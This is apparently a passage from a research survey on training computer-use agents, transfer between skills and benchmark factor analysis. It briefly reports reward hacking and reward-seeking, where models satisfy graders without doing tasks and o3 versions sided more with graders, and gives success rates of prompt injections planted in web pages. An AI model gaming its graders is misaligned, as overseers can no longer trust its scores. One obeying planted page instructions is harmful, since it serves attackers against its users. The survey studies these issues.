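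The Qwen team's results give a rough idea of how much post-training adds. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, the specialised Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% and the general-purpose Qwen3.7 scored 73.3%. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA completed 18.5% and Qwen3.7 only 2.5%. When the team used the same recipe on a model with over a trillion parameters instead of 397 billion, the two scores rose to 87.6% and 21.2%. In this case, specialised training seems to have helped much more than increasing the model's size. But Qwen3.7 had already been through some post-training, so this comparison doesn't show what a base model can do.

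### Learning from demonstrations

Developers usually begin with demonstrations, which record the screenshots, reasoning and actions of a successful attempt. *UI-Mate* (2026) treats each turn as a separate training example. The model receives the instruction, the history and the current screenshot, and the usual next-token loss is computed only on the reasoning and action for that turn.

People who record demonstrations rarely explain their clicks. The Qwen team had a language model write a reason for each step afterwards, then filtered out reasons that didn't fit the screen or the action.

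Training on human demonstrations can make an agent perform worse. According to the *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), training a small open agent, UI-TARS 7B, on 22,500 human recordings cut its score on the OSWorld benchmark from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Training it on 93,000 recordings generated by software raised the score to 45.0%. The software-generated set was larger and exactly matched the layout of the input the agent receives in use, so the result doesn't prove that human demonstrations are worse training data.

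A bigger weakness is that good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they rarely show what to do after, say, picking the wrong date. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that agents trained only by imitation often struggle with long tasks because their errors compound and they have had little practice at recovering.

### Practice on simulated websites

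Reinforcement learning gives the model that practice, but it is hard to run on a real clinic's website. Thousands of attempts would fill the calendar with false bookings, and the developer couldn't reset the site between them. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes using coding agents to build working copies of real sites, each with its own database. After an attempt at our booking task, a program can check whether the database contains an appointment with the right specialist at an allowed time, regardless of which buttons the agent used.

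The Qwen team built about 40,000 tasks, each with an instruction, a starting state and a program that checks the final state. Before reinforcement learning, the team ran the model eight times on each task and kept the task only if some attempts succeeded and some failed. A task the model solves half the time almost always passes this filter, but one it solves 2% of the time has only about a 15% chance of passing.

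Long tasks make it hard to work out which actions caused a success or failure. Suppose the agent picks the wrong month at step 12 and does the next 40 steps perfectly. The final check fails, and training makes all 52 steps less probable. Good steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, so these errors tend to average out, but only over many attempts. *PRO-CUA* (2026) proposes having a model grade every step instead. That would identify the mistake at step 12 much sooner, provided that the grader recognises it and the agent doesn't learn to exploit mistakes the grader misses.

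In the Qwen team's final round of training, reinforcement learning raised the average score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770. The score then fell to 0.762, and the team used the version that had scored 0.770. The gain was modest, but the model had already learned from demonstrations that the team refreshed after each earlier round. The latest published methods follow the same order. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes several rounds of training on verified demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning with a checker for each task.

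The website copies and tasks used for training are expensive. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts a copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 200 copies would cost about $4 million. Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI and heard of prices around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, so 40,000 of them would cost $8 million to $80 million, which helps explain why developers try to generate tasks automatically.

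One researcher told Barber and Denain that many cheap copies are too buggy to be useful. Several people stressed the danger of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the checker without doing the task. Running the copies also takes hardware. The Qwen team had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors, enough to run tens of thousands of simulated computers at once.

### How errors add up, and why recovery matters

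If an agent gets each of $N$ steps right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, its chance of success is $p^N$, as with the steps of a long proof. An agent doing a 50-step task would succeed about 61% of the time with 99% reliability per step, and about 95% of the time with 99.9%.

A small difference in reliability per turn has a larger effect on longer tasks. Qwen-CUA takes an average of 219 turns on an OSWorld 2.0 task. With 99% reliability per turn, the chance of completing 219 turns without an error is 11%. With 99.9% reliability, it is 80%.

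But many mistakes on a website are easy to undo. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of success becomes

$$\big[1-(1-p)(1-r)\big]^N.$$

If the model gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$ and repairs a fraction $r = 0.9$ of its mistakes, it succeeds at a 50-step task 95% of the time. Repairing nine in ten mistakes therefore raises the success rate as much as making one-tenth as many, though repairs take extra steps.

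The agent also has to notice its errors in time. A wrong date, for example, is harmless until the agent confirms the booking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, containing an error, or permanently failed. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of causing permanent failure. Without repairs, the agent would have about an 11% chance of avoiding permanent failure over 100 steps. With a 50% chance of repairing an error at each step, it would have about a 77% chance.

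Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to recover from mistakes, because an agent that picks the wrong date, goes back and books the right one still gets the full reward. So far the results have been limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors.

Mistakes also aren't independent in practice. Once the history contains an error, the model may repeat it or build on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that about a third of failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop, follow this pattern, though deciding which step was wrong can be a matter of judgement. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats $p^N$ as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course.

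### From Operator to GPT-6 Astra

OSWorld, from the research group XLANG Lab, is one of the main tests of computer use. It gives an agent a real desktop with programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, sets it a task, and checks the final state. Epoch AI counts 361 tasks, including about 8% that are deliberately impossible, which the agent should report as such.

The original version of OSWorld appeared in April 2024. XLANG Lab released a corrected version in July 2025 and describes it in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The new version changed most of the instructions and checks, and Epoch AI notes that another 10% of the instructions have changed since. Scores from different dates are therefore only roughly comparable.

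*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a different test, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, matching receipts in an email account with bank charges, and responding to a new email that arrives partway through. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score counts only tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed.

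| Agent | Date | Test | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | January 2025 | OSWorld | 38.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | October 2025 | Online-Mind2Web | Just over 70% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
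| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Not given | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Not given | 72.6% |

People scored 72.4% on the original OSWorld, and the first agent in the table scored about half as high. Google's 2025 model was built mainly for browsers, and its score comes from a separate test of web tasks. By June 2026, browser control no longer needed its own Gemini model, because Google had built it into the main Flash model (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*).

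GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, and the share of tasks it completes in full is probably well below that. Claude Opus 5's result on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard shows how large the difference between the two measures can be. Steel.dev lists a similar gap for Claude Fable 5.1, with 77.9% partial and 41.7% in full, though Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run.

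Astra's speed is the clearer improvement. OpenAI estimates Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from simulations of how long the models take to respond. The scores cover only tasks that work without internet access.

The formula for compounding errors gives a rough prediction of how much harder the long tasks should be. Agents take about 30 steps on an original OSWorld task and often around 300 on the new ones. If Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the short tasks, it should complete about $0.835^{10}$, or 16%, of tasks ten times as long. It completed 20.6%. Some of this agreement is luck, because the prediction was less accurate when Opus 4.8 could take only one action per step. It then used about 190 steps, for which the formula predicts 32%, but it completed only 18.5%.

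Length can't be the only problem, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

### Improvement during a long run

An agent can also get better at a task while it works, without any change to its weights. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, measures this on 134 tasks in fields such as software, science and formal mathematics. Five models had at least 12 hours per task and could submit work, receive feedback and try again. Their average best score so far followed the curve

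$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed to reach half of it, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. If $t_{\text{mid}}$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent reaches half its ceiling after two hours, three-quarters after six and about 86% after twelve.

The curve fits the averages extremely well, and a fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point. Individual tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one, so the data support an S-shape more than this exact formula. *EdgeBench* also reports that how fast new models learn within a task has doubled about every three months.

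ByteDance's EdgeBench excludes tasks whose main difficulty is operating a graphical interface, so it doesn't test browsing. Browser agents don't necessarily improve in the same way. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. The difference may be due to the feedback agents get. An EdgeBench agent can submit its work and learn what is wrong with it, while a browser agent that books the wrong appointment may only see a page confirming the booking.

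### Where browser agents still fail

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents often fail because they lose track of the task, and rarely because they can't click a button or write code. One agent, while working, missed a chat message that changed the rules for a purchase order. Others submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for the missing document. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

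Timing is another weakness. On a travel site in the test, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving. The agent correctly locates the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks, a problem that a person would barely notice.

These results are for models from early and mid-2026. Claude Opus 5 has since more than doubled Opus 4.8's full-completion rate, so some of the faults are probably less common now.

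Attackers can also plant instructions in web pages to hijack the agent. In one test, these attacks succeeded 36.6% of the time against Qwen3.7 and 16.4% against Qwen-CUA, but only 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.8.

Giving an agent a second skill doesn't always help. The Qwen team let Qwen-CUA use a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard on a set of personal computing tasks. It needed an average of 49 turns instead of 64, but its score fell from 58.7% to 55.1%. The team thinks the model hasn't learned when to switch between the two, and proposes training it specifically to choose.

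## How far training in one field improves performance in others

A model trained on olympiad mathematics may also get better at programming or at planning a trip. Researchers call this transfer, a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Transfer can also be negative. Transfusion's small model, for example, lost two points of accuracy on text benchmarks when its developers added images to the training. When new training destroys much of an old skill, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

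If training in one field improves performance in many others, a developer can build a broad model fairly cheaply. Otherwise, a model that is good at fifty tasks is probably good at them because its developer trained it on something close to each one.

### Measuring transfer

To measure transfer between fields, researchers usually train a model on one field, test it on another and compare its score with that of a copy that didn't get that training. The training can raise the score without improving the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, a base model often rambles or gives its answer in a form the grading program can't read, and almost any post-training raises the score by fixing some of that.

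In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning but assigned the rewards at random. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Because these rewards contain no information about mathematics, the training must have brought out something the Qwen model could already do. A careful transfer study would therefore include a copy trained with uninformative rewards as well as one with no extra training, but few do.

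### Mathematics practice and other subjects

In the best-known controlled study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other two learned by imitating solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, one from long reasoning and the other from short, direct solutions. The researchers kept only the solutions with correct final answers.

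| Test | Base model | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short solutions | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of 4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Health care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
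| Conversation, instructions and facts (average of 4 tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

The copy trained by reinforcement improved on every row. The copy that imitated long reasoning learned nearly as much mathematics but got worse at programming, and its average on the last group fell by more than half. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in over 20 openly available reasoning models. Those trained by reinforcement generally also improved in other fields, while those trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

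The planning row is probably the least informative in the table, though its transfer looks the most impressive. ACPBench consists largely of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so guessing would score well above the base model's 10.7. The base model was probably failing to answer in the required form. The copy that imitated short solutions gained the most on planning despite barely improving at mathematics, so mathematical skill can't explain much of the gain.

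This matters because planning dominates the study's summary measure. The Transferability Index divides the average relative gain in other fields by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

Relative gain is the rise in a score divided by the starting score, so a rise from 10 to 60 counts as 5, while a rise from 40 to 60 counts as only 0.5. The model trained by reinforcement learning has an index of about 80 for other kinds of reasoning, but only about 15 if ACPBench is left out. The copy that learned almost no mathematics has an index of 742, because the index divides by the gain in mathematics.

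Even with planning set aside, there is evidence that training in one field improves performance in others. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points and the science score by 15. The base model could already answer many of these questions in the right format, so better formatting is less likely to explain the whole gain.

Format may also explain part of the losses from imitation. On HaluEval, which normally tests whether a model can tell if a passage contains invented information, the copy that imitated long reasoning scored 2.3. Random guessing would get about half right. A score that low suggests the model had stopped giving answers the grader could read, which is a serious fault in a product but doesn't mean the model lost the knowledge.

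Huan and colleagues attribute the difference between reinforcement and imitation to how far each moves the model from its starting point. Reinforcement mostly shifts probability among responses the model was already likely to produce, while imitation pushes it toward another model's wording at every token. Among the tokens that changed most, they found that reinforcement had mainly affected connecting words such as "But" and "So", while imitation had also changed many words irrelevant to the problem.

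The paper also measured how far the average of each model's internal vectors had moved, after reducing those vectors to two dimensions. On mathematics, the average moved 8.5 units in the model trained by reinforcement and 19.2 in the one that imitated long reasoning. On tasks that need little reasoning, the distances were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, but one model scored 53.2 on these tasks and the other 21.1, so the distance moved can't fully explain the difference in performance.

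### Practice across several fields

In a 2025 study of six fields, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems whose answers could be checked automatically, then trained models on single fields and on mixtures. Training on other fields made the models better at mathematics, programming and science. The models improved much less at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output unless they had trained on those tasks directly.

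Cheng and colleagues think the difference comes from the pretraining data, which contains far more mathematics and code than logic puzzles. If they are right, transfer is greatest where the base model already has the most knowledge. That would fit the evidence from competition mathematics, where much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from making existing solutions more reliable. Practice in one field may teach a model to use its knowledge more carefully, which would help in any field where it has a lot, but it wouldn't supply knowledge that pretraining left out.

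Training on text alone can improve a model's performance on images. In 2025, Qianchu Liu and colleagues at Microsoft built X-Reasoner from a model that could already read images. Using only text, they trained it on written solutions with long reasoning and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It got better at answering questions about images and beat similar models trained on images. Additional text-only training on medicine improved it further on medical images.

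Models can sometimes answer a question about a picture from the wording alone, but that probably doesn't explain why X-Reasoner got better at such questions after text-only training. The model also improved on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark whose designers removed questions that text-only models could answer. More likely, the original model already extracted most of what it needed from the image but reasoned badly about it. Text-only practice could improve that reasoning, though it would do little for a model that misread the image.

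This is a different kind of benefit from the one between drawing and understanding images, which depended heavily on the two tasks sharing a format.

### What might carry over

One proposed cause of transfer is that different tasks use the same internal features. Minyoung Huh and colleagues extended this idea to separate networks in their 2024 paper "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis". They argued that as networks get larger and better, their internal descriptions of the world become more alike, even if one network learned from text and another from images, because all of them are approaching a description of the same underlying reality.

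To test this, Huh and colleagues took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten the two models had in common. Larger language models matched the vision models better, but the best score was about 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but far below the maximum of 1. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

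Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić objected in 2026 that common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the vectors disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. So a language model and a vision model may both place a picture or description of a heron near one of a stork, without arranging everything else the same way.

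Even strong similarity wouldn't guarantee transfer, as with the unified models that could draw a player's shirt number but not state it.

The other main proposal is that models learn reusable habits. In 2025, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues studied four: checking one's work, backtracking from a dead end, setting smaller goals and working backwards from the target. They used the same reinforcement learning to train two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown more of the four habits before this training.

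Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked about as well, provided they contained the habits. This is good evidence that the habits themselves matter. But the experiment used a single game, so it doesn't show that a model carries a habit from one field to another.

If training transfers habits such as rechecking work, it should help more in fields that depend on reasoning than in those that depend on recall. A model can check a sum or a line of code by thinking it through again, but it can't work out the date of a battle that way if it doesn't remember it. The results of Huan and colleagues somewhat support this. Reinforcement learning on mathematics added 15 points on graduate science but under 3 on health care exams, which probably rely more on recall.

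There is also evidence that reinforcement learning changes a network in a simple way. Each layer stores its weights in large grids of numbers, and any change to a grid can be broken into a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest pattern, and the model retained over 99% of its improvement in reasoning. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, this reduces the numbers needed to describe the change from nearly 17 million to about 8,200.

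Reinforcement learning could make a simple change to a model and still improve only some kinds of reasoning. *Neural Thickets* (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models, without any further training, and kept the altered copies that did best on a task. Many altered copies of a large pretrained model beat the original, but they tended to be specialists, good at different tasks. So pretraining may leave many abilities within easy reach, and a small change that improves one needn't improve the others.

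### Why variety might favour general strategies

Developers now train models on many fields at once, which may change what the models learn. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework, which Teun van der Weij and his co-authors call Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

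Suppose a model can solve problems in one field with either a trick that works only there or a general strategy that works in every field. In this made-up example, the trick starts with 100 times the general strategy's weight. Each round of practice in the field multiplies the trick's weight by 1.10, while each round in any field multiplies the general strategy's weight by 1.08. After 100 rounds in one field, the trick still has over 600 times the general strategy's weight. If the developer instead spreads the 100 rounds evenly over ten fields, each field's trick gets only ten rounds, while the general strategy gets all 100 and ends with about eight times the weight of each trick.

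A strategy that works in every field can still be undesirable. Careful checking works in every field, but so does working out what the grader wants and supplying it, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is the framework's example of a strategy that varied training favours. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy model, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it takes over. The boundary at which it takes over is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. This complicates transfer studies, because a model that has become better at guessing what graders reward could score higher in many fields without having become more capable in any of them.

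Evidence from real models is mixed. Earlier in 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run and found that later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models were trained very differently, so both results could be right.

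Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* that developers keep adding training environments because transformers are still poor at combining familiar skills to solve unfamiliar problems. If so, every new field needs its own training data. They propose improving the harness, the ordinary program that calls the model and determines what each call contains.

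A good harness breaks a long task into pieces that each resemble something the model was trained on. To search 500 contracts for a clause or 500 emails for a promise, a harness can have the model read one document at a time and then combine the results. What the model learned on the contracts then helps with the emails. Zhang and Khattab report that training within such a harness carries over to longer tasks and to other fields. If so, some of the generality comes from the harness rather than the network.

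### A model that can hack without the hacking data

Companies rarely publish what happens when they leave a field out of training. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, published such results in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. It has the same base as its predecessor, K3, and the main difference is that it had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

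Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data (mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. To limit misuse, it removed both from the public version's training but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

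In Moonshot's test, the model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel. It must write an attack that runs code of its choice with the usual protections switched on. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

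The full training added 57.2 points to K3's score, and training without the security data added 47.7. This looks like strong transfer from ordinary programming to hacking, but removing the security data also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

The surviving 47.7 points have several possible explanations besides transfer:

- Moonshot filtered the later stages of training, but the base model came from K3, so any security material in its pretraining was still there.
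- A filter catches data that is recognisably about security. Ordinary code is full of bug reports and patches, and a patch shows a reader where the flaw was.
- Writing an attack consists largely of reading unfamiliar code, testing guesses and debugging. Practice at programming may simply be practice at most of the task.

Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this is misleading if, as he also reports, the reinforcement learning included security tasks. The released version was trained without those tasks and still beat K3 easily, so the ability doesn't depend on them. Programming and security probably overlap too much for a developer to remove one skill and keep the other. The figures come from Moonshot's own test and cover two neighbouring fields, so they are little evidence of whether programming practice would help with, for example, medicine.

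### Proteins and a simulated robot

Protein design is further from a language model's usual work, and scientists normally use specialised biology models for it. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

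That rate is useful because a laboratory can test many candidates at once. As a rough comparison, the specialised design model RFdiffusion had a 19% success rate in its developers' tests in 2023, though those tests used different targets and their own standard for binding.

The main difficulty is deciding how much GPT-6.2 contributed, because specialised models helped to supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. An engineer could estimate the language model's share by replacing it with a simple script that runs the same tools and comparing the success rates. It also isn't clear that the ability appeared without relevant training. Biologists write proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, so papers and databases on the web contain many sequences that a language model can learn from. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about GPT-6.2's training to rule out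 dedicated biology data.

The robot result raises similar doubts. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave several language models control of a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. With so few episodes, its true success rate on those tasks could plausibly be between about 51% and 71%.

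How surprising this is depends on what the language model had to control. A walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second, much faster than a large language model can respond. If a separate controller handles balance and the language model chooses where to go and what to pick up, the job resembles operating a browser, which Astra has had plenty of practice doing. The result would be more surprising if the model set every joint angle itself. Astra's developers may also have trained it on simulated robots.

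For both cases, the missing evidence is the kind that Moonshot provided, a version of the same model trained without the relevant data.

### Robot models that lost their language

Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results from an older test, MultiNet v1.0, which they introduced in *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, the robot model π0 and Magma, a model meant for both screens and robots, on questions about physical common sense and three-dimensional scenes, object recognition, calling software functions, a cooperative cooking game and robot control. They concluded that none of the three was consistently general.

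π0 gave the most dramatic result. Its developers had started from PaliGemma, a small model that reads images and writes text, and trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot movements. On the language tasks it scored close to zero and often just repeated the fragment "increa".

π0 did forget some of its language ability, but the test made the loss look worse. Its developers had replaced PaliGemma's text output with one that produces movements. To test π0's language, Guruprasad and colleagues put its weights back into the original PaliGemma and reused the old text output, which had never been trained to work with the altered weights. They didn't report how an unmodified PaliGemma does on the same questions, so some of the failure may predate the robot training. Nothing in π0's training rewarded it for keeping its language ability, either. A developer who wanted both skills would have mixed text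 into the robot data.

Magma's failures were milder. It often gave coordinates when the answer should have been a word, probably because its training included marking positions on screens and in videos. This is a fairly shallow form of negative transfer, in which the model uses the answer format of one task in another.

GPT-5 matters most here, and the evidence that it "degraded" is weak. It had the best scores on the language and vision tasks. To the researchers' surprise, it also had the lowest error on robot control, although nobody had presented it as a robot model. However, its prompt contained the minimum, maximum and average of many of the robot's movements, so it could have kept its error low by choosing values near the average.

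GPT-5's clearest failure was the cooking game, in which all three models did badly. The two players can combine their moves in 36 ways, and the test counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the recorded move exactly, so a different move that would have worked just as well counted as wrong. GPT-5 also solved only 37% of the function-calling tasks, a figure that Guruprasad and colleagues took from another leaderboard.

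They blame the models' architecture for these failures and call for new designs. Their experiment doesn't support this explanation, because it compared three finished models with different training and didn't vary the architecture while holding the training data fixed.

Newer results contradict some of the earlier findings. In 2025, a general-purpose model tested on MultiNet could predict a robot's recorded movements fairly well with help from its prompt. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed whole tasks with a simulated body more than half the time. Training a model for robots also doesn't have to destroy its language ability, since Gemini Robotics-ER 2 still answers in text. But MultiNet compared single movements with a recording, while Astra's test counted finished tasks, so researchers can't tell from the two scores how much of the progress came from transfer. To measure that, they would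 have to test Astra on MultiNet's tasks alongside a copy that had never been trained to control anything.

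## What correlated benchmark scores say about a general ability

Benchmark scores are much easier to get than results from experiments that retrain a model without some of its data. If the models that do well at graduate science also do well at programming and following instructions, one general ability might explain all three. Psychologists have debated the same inference about people since 1904.

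### Spearman's method

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, a positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a single general intelligence, which he called g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes a statistical g from a causal one. A single number can summarise people's scores well even if no single capacity produced them.

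To apply the method to AI, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales each column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because of its units, then computes the correlation between each pair of columns.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights constrained to add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is $\lambda_1$, the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. Each of the $k$ columns has a variance of 1, so the total variance is $k$ and the component's share of it is $\lambda_1/k$.

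If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the share is easy to work out. The table of correlations has 1 on its diagonal and $r$ everywhere else, so multiplying it by a column of ones gives $1 + (k-1)r$ in every position. Therefore

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + (k-1)r, \qquad \frac{\lambda_1}{k} = r + \frac{1-r}{k}.$$

When all the benchmarks correlate equally, the best one-number summary is the plain average of the scores. For 12 benchmarks that all correlate at 0.79, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, $\lambda_1$, is 9.69, or 81% of the variance, and each of the other 11 eigenvalues is only 0.21.

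*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 real benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79 and found a first eigenvalue of 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance. The average correlation and the share of variance don't match exactly because the real correlations vary, and because the 0.79 is an average of rank correlations while the eigenvalue comes from ordinary ones. Still, saying that one component explains 79% of the variance adds very little to saying that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.8.

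### Components and factors

A principal component summarises all the variance in the table, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as wrong answer keys or an odd format. Factor analysis tries to set that part aside. It describes a model's rescaled scores $z$ as

$$z = \Lambda f + \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ holds the model's values on a few hidden factors, $\Lambda$ holds the loadings (how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor), and $\varepsilon$ is the part peculiar to each benchmark. The factors have to account only for the variance that benchmarks have in common.

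Researchers often report the first factor's share of this common variance, which differs from its share of the total variance. Zhu extracted three factors, which accounted for 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of variance. The first accounts for 74.5% of the common variance ($7.79/10.45$) but only 65% of the total variance of 12 units. If Zhu had extracted only one factor, its share of the common variance would have been 100% by definition.

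Researchers commonly use parallel analysis to decide how many factors are real. They generate many random tables the same size as the original data and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the eigenvalue of the same rank in 95% of the random tables. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with 1.79 for the random tables. The second was 0.91, compared with 1.57, so only one factor passed.

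### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

Zhu's scores come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself with the same software, so the scores are unusually comparable. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to keep, but the main results use only the 96 with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

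Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. They include GDPval, which tests professional tasks, and a test of multi-step banking procedures. The other eight cover scientific and general knowledge, physics, coding, long documents and following instructions.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds only 59 minutes before capturing the data, and deposited the plan publicly afterwards. The second hypothesis had two parts, both about release dates.

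| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
| Adjusting for date shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | All four load mainly on it | Only one factor retained | No |
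| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Gain clearly above zero | Squared error lower by 0.037 | Yes |

To adjust for date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals, which measure how far each model is above or below what is typical for its release date. The general factor's share would collapse if the factor were only a shared upward trend, and would stay the same if it had nothing to do with time. The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

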